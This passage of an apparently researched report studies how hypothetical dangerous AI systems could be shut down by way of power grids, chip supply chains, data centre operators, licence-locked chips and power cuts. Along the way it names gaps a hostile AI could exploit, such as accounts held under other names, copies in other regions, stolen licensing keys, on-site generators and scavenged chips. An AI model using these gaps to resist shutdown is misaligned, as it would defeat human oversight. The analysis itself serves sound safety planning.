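The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and each depends on the other to work. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners fail with them. The losses break A into clusters, and every node outside the largest cluster stops working. Their partners in B stop too, which breaks up B and disables more nodes in A. The failures pass back and forth until either a cluster remains that is connected in both networks or almost nothing is left.

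For random graphs, the outcome follows from a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, P the share still working at the end and k the mean degree. A node's chance of having no link to the working cluster is e^(−kP). A single network therefore gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

In the coupled system a node must belong to the working cluster in both networks, so the chance enters twice:

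P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The first equation has a solution above zero only when p is more than 1/k, and the second only when p is at least 2.4554/k. At a mean degree of 4, these thresholds are 25 per cent and about 61 per cent. Random failure of 39 per cent of the nodes is therefore enough to destroy the coupled system, compared with 75 per cent for a single network.

The coupled system also collapses suddenly, whereas a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as p approaches its threshold. At mean degree 4, if 62 per cent of the coupled system's nodes survive the initial failure, 37 per cent are still working at the end, but if 61 per cent survive, practically none are. A single network that initially lost the same 39 per cent would keep about 54 per cent of its nodes connected.

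Hubs offer less protection when networks are coupled. A single scale-free network with an exponent of 3 or less can lose almost any share of its nodes at random and still have a large connected cluster, but two coupled networks of this kind collapse once a large enough share fails. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does. For a given mean degree, a network with bigger hubs also has more nodes with few links, which are easy to disconnect. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, at the same mean degree, coupled networks with a broader spread of degrees were more vulnerable to random failures.

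The hub result seems to help the off-switch, since fewer closures would have a larger effect, but it depends on the rule that a node outside the largest cluster stops working. A data centre with its own generators breaks that rule, and so does any part of a grid that can balance supply and demand by itself. The dependence is also often one-way, since Cedar's data centre needs the grid but the grid can run without it. The two-way dependence is between the grid and its control network, and the AI systems are customers of the grid. Valdez and colleagues warn that such models show how a system might behave and do not predict what a particular one will do. They cite the Italian blackout of 2003 as a real case in which failing communications made a grid failure worse.

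A cascade can also spread through overload within a single network. In one model that Valdez and colleagues describe, each node carries a load equal to the number of shortest paths that run through it, and fails if rerouting pushes that load past a fixed margin above its initial level. In a network with hubs, the failure of a random node rarely spreads, but losing the most heavily loaded node can greatly shrink the working network.

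Coupling and overload both make a shutdown spread further and harder to confine. If officials cut communications in one region to isolate Birch, and the grid's controllers use the same lines, the region may lose power and the failure may spread beyond it. Near the threshold, officials could not safely make small cuts and watch the effect of each, because the last one might bring down everything. They may still have time to react, since Valdez and colleagues report that a cascade close to the threshold goes through a slow phase before the final collapse. During this phase, a small effort could halt it.

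### Where the Internet and the power grids overlap

*Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (Abdu Jyothi, 2023) measures how much of the Internet relies on the same power grids. It maps the world's 43 wide-area synchronous grids, in each of which all the generators run in step at one frequency. The continental United States has three of these grids, while a single grid covers more than 20 countries in continental Europe. Nearly 65 per cent of the public Internet infrastructure it examined, including routers, exchange points and the root servers of the Internet's naming system, was in fewer than ten grids.

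Cloud computing is also concentrated. Amazon divided its data centres into 87 "availability zones", and customers spread their systems across zones so that one failure won't stop everything. Abdu Jyothi found only 19 after counting all zones that share a power grid as a single zone. If Alder had copies in three North American zones, all three could be on the same grid.

A small fault or mistake can shut down a whole grid. Operators generally design grids to survive the loss of any one component, but rarely pay for protection against several failing at once. In July 2012, a link in India overloaded and its protection system responded incorrectly, which started blackouts that affected over 400 million people. In June 2019, mistakes during a tower repair cut power to 48 million people in Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay.

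These figures measure what would lose its outside power supply if an entire grid failed, but a data centre with working generators would not stop immediately. Abdu Jyothi notes that some large data centres have turned to renewable power, which may be generated locally, while the routers and cables that connect them mostly still rely on the regional grid. In a blackout, such a data centre could lose its connections and keep computing, as Cedar's did after the exchange closed.

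A synchronous grid has no single place where somebody can turn it off, and it may consist of several regional grids run by different companies, so having fewer than ten grids does not mean having fewer than ten switches. The blackouts in India and South America were accidents. To get the same result deliberately, people would have to cause a cascade without being sure where it would end. Closing substations one by one is easier to control, but the number of sites then becomes a problem again.

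Most countries are joining their grids, because sharing reserves makes power cheaper and more secure. Abdu Jyothi found only one publicly known case of a country splitting its grid for resilience, when China separated Yunnan province from its southern grid. With each merger, fewer grids would have to fail to stop Alder, Birch and Cedar, but more people would lose power at the same time.

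## Chip fabrication as a slow-acting chokepoint

The industry that makes AI chips is far more concentrated than the Internet or the power grids. One manufacturer in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that chip factories are so expensive and so few that governments could delay brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer, by regulating the factories worldwide. The same reasoning applies to AI, but regulation could only delay it, because installed chips keep running and depend on the factories only when they need to be replaced.

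### From the lithography machine to the server

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML has mastered at scale, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. ASML also has an estimated 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion machines, the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports. An EUV machine costs about $300 million and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory.

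Customers already want more machines than ASML can build. Shilov (2026) reports that demand will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 and that customers are trying to place orders for 2030 (*ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). Gore-Langton (2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 per cent in 2028 (*ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

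Replacing ASML would take many years. ASML needed 18 years to go from its first demonstration extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in 2001 to commercial ones in 2019, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence*. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that a competitor would also need mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine patterns without EUV, but CSIS explains that they work point by point, which is too slow for mass production.

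In the next stage, logic fabrication, a factory called a fab turns wafers into processors. Taiwan's TSMC leads, and its main rivals at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. A new advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to the Samsung engineer. Its staff then need another one to two years of trial runs before enough chips work, and a single wafer can spend months in production. Building a replacement from scratch would therefore take roughly three to six years, even if ASML had machines to spare.

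AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed them data very quickly. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. China's experience suggests that these companies would be hard to replace. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Chinese memory makers had a record year in 2026, but none of them was yet producing HBM in volume.

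In advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with dense wiring. TSMC does much of this work too. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the packaged chips into servers. Packaging plants are probably quicker to replace than fabs because they don't need EUV machines. Server assembly is even easier to replace, since several large companies already do it in several countries.

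Rival AI systems share most of this chain. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Lee about how soon AI could do without people. Cotra notes there that TSMC is the bottleneck even for companies that design their own chips, such as Google. Even if Alder runs on Nvidia's chips and Birch on Google's, both depend on the same fabs.

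The most concentrated stage of the chip supply chain is also the slowest to have an effect when it stops. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC could go on making chips with the ones it has. If TSMC stopped, packaging plants and server makers would keep working until their stocks ran out. Closing every server factory would almost immediately stop new computing capacity from arriving, but there are more of these factories, and other companies could replace them more easily.

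### China's separate chain

A second complete chip supply chain would end the shared dependency, because it would keep running if the first were shut down. China has been trying to build one, partly because the United States and its allies have blocked ASML from selling it EUV machines.

Chinese companies already design and sell AI chips in large numbers. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic chips have more than half of the Chinese market. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 per cent of that market and Huawei 28 per cent, with 572,000 chips shipped, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

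Most of the advanced Chinese designs are made by one manufacturer, SMIC. It has no EUV machines, so it uses ASML's DUV machines and prints each layer in several passes. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, estimated from SMIC's 7-nanometre chips that the company was roughly five years behind TSMC. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* describes 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for the same SMIC production lines in 2026, with Huawei taking 43 per cent of the advanced capacity and Cambricon 11 per cent. China's supply chain therefore has its own chokepoint, but foreign governments can't order it closed because it is inside China.

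China's chip supply chain is weakest in lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic suppliers provided 35 per cent of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. They provided only 18 per cent of the lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging. A state-owned company planned to build about five immersion lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. Many critical components of the Chinese machines still come from Japan.

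China also has a prototype EUV machine. TrendForce (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, says engineers completed it in early 2025 with parts from older ASML systems. It generates EUV light but, as of that report, had not produced a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. Huawei is also exploring ways to do without EUV, such as printing each layer in four passes, but according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), it is unclear whether this can produce cutting-edge chips.

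High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other weak point. Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source, according to Downing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it also expects Nvidia to get much more computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

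The two chains have separate factories and governments but still share some suppliers. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would exploit this by banning the servicing of ASML machines already installed at China's leading chipmakers. According to Tom's Hardware, these machines produce every advanced chip China makes. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market, so a ban might gradually weaken the fabs without closing them.

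The second chain is small but may still be dangerous. China has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it made itself, while 72 per cent went to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Huawei chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia have the power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but about five times the 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. If Cedar's owner rented this site, a halt at TSMC would not even stop Cedar from adding chips.

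### How fast the installed chips would wear out

If every fab in the world closed tomorrow, including China's, the last new chips would still be installed. After that, the number in use would fall only as chips broke.

If a fraction r of the chips fails each year, the share left after t years is (1 − r)^t. Half remain when this equals 0.5, which happens at

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, half of them will have failed after 0.693/0.0943, or about 7.3 years. This assumes that chips fail at the same rate whatever their age, but they would probably fail faster towards the end of their lives.

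The 9 per cent annual failure rate is a common estimate, which CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes from the data scientist David Bader. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* derives the same rate from Meta's training of Llama 3. Over 54 days, faults in the processors caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused 72. That is 220 faults among 16,384 chips, or about 9 per cent a year. The rate of permanent loss should be lower, because a chip that interrupts a job may work again after a restart or a repair.

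*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates that about 4 per cent of GPUs fail permanently each year. One of its checks uses data from Delta, an academic system where 8 of 608 H100s had a lasting type of memory failure in 146 days, or 3.3 per cent a year. Eight cases are too few for a precise rate, and they cover only one type of failure. At 4 per cent a year, half of the stock would remain after 17 years.

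Experience with older chips also points to long lives. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the Summit supercomputer ran more than 27,000 Nvidia chips from 2018 to 2024, and finds no sign that its operators bought a second set. Google has said some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still fully in use. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip that went on sale in 2020.

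Estimates of about three years usually refer to how long a chip stays profitable. Fortune (2026) cites figures in which an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, although it could physically run much longer. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre has a limited supply of electricity and newer chips do more with each watt, so it eventually becomes profitable to replace chips that still work. If production stopped, there would be no newer chips to switch to, and owners would have good reason to keep the old ones, run them more gently and take parts from broken ones.

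The decay is also much smaller than the growth a halt would prevent. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the group's November 2026 figures show it growing 2.6-fold in a year. The table compares a halt with three more years of growth at the 2.6-fold rate, taking today's stock as 100.

| Years from now | Production continues | Halt, 4% loss a year | Halt, 9% loss a year |
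|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 96 | 91 |
| 2 | 676 | 92 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,758 | 88 | 75 |

Growth may well slow, since fabs and power supplies take years to build. But even if it slowed a great deal, nearly all of the difference would come from chips that were never made rather than chips that broke, so it hardly matters here whether the true rate of loss is 4 per cent or 9.

A halt in fabrication caps the world's total stock of chips but not each system's share. Epoch AI reports that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so Birch's owner could still expand its computing power several times over by buying or renting chips from others. Better software would also let each system do more with the chips it had.

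In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis propose a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. These chips are made in a few dozen advanced fabs, and rival states could verify from satellite images and electricity use that the fabs had closed. Barnett et al. write that controlling existing chips as well would help but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI "by decades".

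That claim holds only if dangerous AI needs much more computing power than the world already has. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that how well the plan works depends on how soon governments adopt it, and the world's stock of computing power has grown severalfold since the start of 2025. If one of the three systems is already dangerous on its present chips, a moratorium comes too late to stop it. Unless those chips have a built-in way to disable them, people would have to act on the data centres instead.

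### How long AI systems would need people

The chip supply chain also depends on people to mine the raw materials, service the machines and build the fabs. Until machines can do this work, an AI system that destroyed or alienated its human workforce would eventually run out of working hardware. Alder, Birch and Cedar share this dependency as much as they share any grid.

This dependency would end with what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would first have to maintain the power stations and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and put up new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would also need new technology to replace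 materials that ran short. Today's supply chain spans 13 countries and more than 60 companies, according to Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

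Lee's doubts come mostly from watching robots reach the market. Six years before their debate, small delivery robots on a university campus seemed to work well and to be about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly long before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a driver. Lee expects humanoid robots to follow the same path, taking another 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable machines. Today's robots lack the sense of touch and fine control of a human hand. They also break down, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is little use for maintaining a power station.

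Specialised machines might do almost all of the work much sooner, but Lee thinks the rest will be hard to automate. When a machine can't do a task, somebody has to go to a particular mine in Chile, or crawl under a particular floor to connect a cable. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

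Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because chips are so profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by reading and experimenting. On this view, robots are limited mainly by their AI. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. These aren't very useful yet, but better AI could make the same hardware more useful. Cotra also thinks very capable systems might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

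If robot production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, it would reach about 10 million a year after ten years, for a total of about 20 million robots. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, so that total would be roughly enough only if each robot could replace a person and most were still working. Lee doubts both conditions, and ten years of uninterrupted doubling is itself optimistic.

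The Samsung engineer writes that advanced chip fabs already run automatically, except for equipment maintenance and repair. Humanoid robots would therefore add little to output, and they would need months of testing before they were allowed near a $300 million machine. The engineer estimates that even AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed, with capable robots to help, would raise the growth of advanced chip production only from 14 per cent a year to about 17 or 18 per cent over the next two to three years. Concrete would still take about a month to reach full strength, and engineers would still have to run real wafers to find problems.

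These limits are a stronger argument against a sudden expansion than against self-sufficiency. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes adequacy, the point where machines can just barely produce something without people, from the later point where people contribute less than the machines do. Adequacy would be enough to keep a population of AI systems running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the stock of AI chips in January 2026 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. If 4 per cent failed each year, replacing them would take about 600,000 H100-equivalents a year. Shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. But making even a small number of advanced chips requires nearly the whole supply chain, from pure quartz to EUV mirrors.

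With solar panels, which last for decades, and a few robots able to swap parts, a small group of AI systems could also scavenge the millions of chips that other systems no longer used. The group would be far from self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, but it could keep running for many years after chip production stopped.

The number of people that AI systems need matters well before it reaches zero. While they need tens of millions, hostile AI systems would depend on the cooperation of a large part of society, and people could withdraw it. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that low soon, but expects that AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. These workers would need much less expertise than today's engineers, so they would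 be easier to recruit or replace.

People would keep some power over chip production even if it were fully automated. Workers could no longer stop a fab by walking out, but it would still be at a known location and need electricity.

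## Data centres as the place where AI systems can be stopped

Chips that are already running depend on the building around them and on the company that operates it. A shutdown in the data centres could work within hours, whereas closing chip factories would take years to have much effect. The number of companies or buildings a shutdown would have to reach depends on how the world's AI computing power is distributed.

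### How many owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft held just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Together, the five companies held an estimated 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

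If 5 million is a quarter of the known AI compute, the total is about 20 million. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold about 11 million, or 55 per cent, so all three would have to stop to remove half of it.

Removing 80 per cent of the computing capacity would require shutting down chips belonging to at least eight owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates attributes about 852,000 H100-equivalents to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and about 550,000 to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Together with the five largest owners, they hold about 78 per cent of the total. The remaining owners are mostly much smaller. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

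Removing 95 per cent of the world's AI computing power would mean stopping dozens of owners, including some Chinese ones. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, so stopping every other owner would still fall slightly short. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 13 per cent.

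The United States could reach most of the rest, and its share is growing. It received 78 per cent of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, above its average of 72 per cent since 2022, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but a smaller share of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

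### How many sites

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres, counting buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site if they share an operator or a hardware owner. In late 2026 it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW). The five largest accounted for 28 per cent of that:

- SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts)
- Amazon's New Carlisle site, used by Anthropic (1,037)
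- Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, used by OpenAI (824)
- Meta's Prometheus (676)
- Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (636)

These figures give a minimum and a maximum for the number of sites people would have to close. No other site is larger than 636 megawatts, which sets the minimum. The other 94 average 120 megawatts, which sets the maximum, since people would close the larger ones first.

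| Share to remove | Owners, of all known compute (end of 2025) | Sites, of the power at the 99 known sites (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 11 to 34 |
| 80% | At least 8 | 18 to 73 |
| 95% | Dozens, some of them Chinese | 22 to 93 |

The true numbers of sites probably lie well inside these ranges. The two columns have different totals because the 99 sites hold only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the site data estimates that part at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. On the central estimate, closing all 99 sites would stop less than half of the world's AI compute, and closing the five largest would stop about 13 per cent.

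Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's records for each site, lists Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, China, at 169 megawatts and about 32,000 H100-equivalents. A CoreWeave site in Georgia has the same computing capacity with newer chips and 28 megawatts. The Zhangbei estimate is low for the site's power because Epoch AI assumes it uses a weak chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

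### What the data miss

Epoch AI finds AI data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images. In the images, a site can be recognised by its rows of cooling fans, its generators and its substation. Anyone planning a shutdown could find the largest sites the same way. The method is weaker for sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of computing power, and for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

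The ownership data have different gaps. They cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, but not the hundreds of thousands of chips Meta designed for itself or those of smaller Chinese makers. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot fully list. Many are small cloud companies outside the United States, and some of these are part of projects that governments promote to make their countries less dependent on foreign AI.

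Neither dataset reliably shows who is using the chips. Cloud companies often keep secret which customers use which site. If Cedar became dangerous, officials could use public data to find the large data centres, but they might need the cloud company to tell them which ones Cedar was running in.

### One order or one event

When one company owns many data centres, one order can reach all of them. If Google's management decided to stop all the company's AI chips, the decision would apply to every Google data centre, in whatever country. A single event, such as a fire or a flood, can also stop chips that belong to several owners if the chips are in the same place.

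Ownership can be concentrated without location being concentrated, and vice versa. Google owns all its chips but spreads them over many places. In New Albany, Ohio, several companies have data centres close together. Epoch AI's researchers were studying Meta's Prometheus site in a business park there when they found Amazon and Microsoft data centres nearby. No single company could order all three companies' sites to stop, but a disaster in the area might affect them all. Texas has 15 of the 99 known sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

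In the available data, ownership is far more concentrated than location. People trying to stop most AI systems would therefore do better to start with a few companies than with a list of buildings.

Several companies can also be involved in one site. At Abilene, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the property, Oracle buys all of the computing power and OpenAI uses it. If one company refuses to cooperate, officials can approach another. Shutting down a shared site can also cause unintended damage. SpaceX's cluster in Atlanta occupies only part of a building, so cutting power to the whole building would also stop the other tenants.

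### Why rivals share hosts

Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. One reason is the cost of building it. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Building 1.9 GW would have cost OpenAI $57 billion to $72 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt. Few companies can supply capacity on this scale, so competitors often rent from the same ones.

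Developers with their own data centres also rent capacity from each other. SpaceX rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Meta has signed contracts with CoreWeave and Google, although Google competes with Meta in AI. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

| Host | Competing developers that use its chips |
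|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI, ByteDance |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Meta |
| Google | Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind |
| SpaceX | Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI |

Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese customers, including ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), from data centres outside China. An American company could therefore switch off some of a Chinese developer's computing, even though neither it nor the US government can reach the data centres in China.

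Hosts that share no customers may still use the same chips. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute, and the five largest owners hold about 60 per cent of what it has sold. A fault in Nvidia's software, or a switch built into its chips, could affect nearly all large hosts. Neither would stop the chips Google designs for itself, which amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total.

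Some rival developers may become less dependent on shared hosts. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's chips directly from Broadcom, the company that supplies them to Google. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10 to 20 per cent of the chips of this type made in 2026. If other developers do the same, a shutdown will have to reach more owners.

### Shutdown by the operator

The simplest way to stop the machines in a data centre is for the operator to turn them off. Its staff can stop new jobs from starting, end the ones that are running, disconnect the servers and finally cut their power. They also control the backup generators, which would keep a site running if outsiders cut its grid supply. Barnett and colleagues rated controls at the level of the data centre as highly ready in 2025, meaning that no technological hurdle remained. Whether a government can order an operator to use these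 controls is a separate legal question.

A full shutdown by the large hosts would stop much more than the leading AI systems. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimates, a little under a third of the world's total. The rest ran other work, such as product recommendations, search features and other companies' software.

Withdrawing cloud accounts is more precise. The provider cancels a customer's credentials and ends its jobs. This is a selective shutdown, but it would work as a collective one if all the main providers did it at once to all the dangerous systems. The providers would have to know which accounts to close, and Alder might hold accounts under other names or rent through a reseller that the provider knows only as an ordinary customer.

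The providers would also have to act together, because a customer that loses one host can look for another. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and Parler was back online about a month later with a different host.

### Chips that need a licence

A third method would build the stop into the chip. The chip would run only while it held a valid licence, a short message naming that chip and stating how long, or for how many operations, it may run. The licensing authority would sign each licence with a secret digital key, and a protected part of the chip would check the signature. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. The authority could therefore shut down Alder, Birch and Cedar by ceasing to issue licences, without sending anyone to the data centres.

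Shorter licences stop the chips sooner but make an accidental shutdown more likely. If licences last a week and expire at evenly spread times, half of the chips are still running three and a half days after the authority stops renewing licences. If licences last a minute, as in the design Nitzberg suggested, the shutdown is almost immediate, but a brief fault in the licensing service would also stop every chip.

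No large AI data centre is known to work this way. In 2024 James Petrie published a design that would add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software inside the chip. Petrie thought that Nvidia's H100 probably had the necessary security features, but that someone with physical access to a chip might still defeat the lock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more secure approach, in which a separate processor beside the AI chip controls what it may do. An enclosure around them could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use. Barnett and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic and gave controls built into hardware their lowest rating for readiness, which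 means that even working prototypes were missing.

If the lock were fitted only to new chips and the stock of computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips without locks would still make up 38 per cent of the stock after one year and 15 per cent after two. Like a halt in chip production, locking only new chips would come too late to stop a system that was already dangerous on today's chips.

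Chip makers object to the idea. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because a built-in control would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. Reber compared the proposals to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device with built-in government access, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since customers who fear a foreign off-switch may buy from someone else. A few days before Reber's statement, China's Internet regulator had summoned the company over suspicions that the chips it sold there contained such controls.

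Reber's security argument is strongest against a single key that controls every chip. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and a dangerous AI system that obtained it could keep itself running. A government that held it could threaten to stop another country's hospitals or army. Requiring several parties to sign each licence would make theft harder, but any one of them could cause a shutdown by refusing. If any one party could sign alone, a shutdown would require all of them to refuse.

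### What recent outages stopped

Several cloud failures in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which systems would stop together. On 12 June 2025, Google added a faulty policy record with some blank fields to the system that checks whether customers' requests are allowed. The record spread to all of Google's regions within seconds, and the checking system crashed around the world because sites thousands of kilometres apart shared Google's software. Some of the network company Cloudflare's services also failed, because one of its storage services relied on Google.

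Amazon's outage on 20 October 2025 began when two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database service in northern Virginia. Many other Amazon services depended on that database, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. It took down the AI search service Perplexity and many other sites.

In both cases, machines that customers had already started generally kept running. According to Google's and Amazon's accounts of the incidents, the failures mainly blocked new requests and new machines. So a shutdown that disabled only a cloud company's management software might leave Birch running, and might also take away the tools staff would use to stop it.

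Physical damage to a data centre can stop the machines inside it. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline. The fire destroyed fewer than 100 of them, but staff turned off most of the others to protect the equipment. Restoring them all took weeks, and a file store used by civil servants was lost because it had no copy at another site.

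In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon advised its customers there to move their work to other regions, and those with copies elsewhere could do so. For the same reason, damaging a few sites is a poor way to stop an AI system that already has copies in other regions.

Moving to new hosts would be harder for a large AI system than for an ordinary website. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twice as many as CoreWeave owned. If OpenAI's main hosts all stopped at once, probably no other cloud company would have that much spare capacity, although a single copy of one model would need far less.

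## Cutting electric power

Cutting the electricity would switch off Alder, Birch and Cedar alike. But engineers design large data centres to keep running when the grid fails, and some sites now generate their own power.

### What happens when the grid supply fails

A large data centre usually takes power from high-voltage lines through its own substation. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics that steady the voltage. If the grid voltage drops, the batteries take over within milliseconds while diesel generators start up. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) explains how a fast electronic switch, the batteries and the generators together keep the servers running.

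The batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, and the generators need about a minute to take over. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours' worth on site. Many operators store enough for a day or two and have contracts for more, so a site can run for weeks if deliveries continue.

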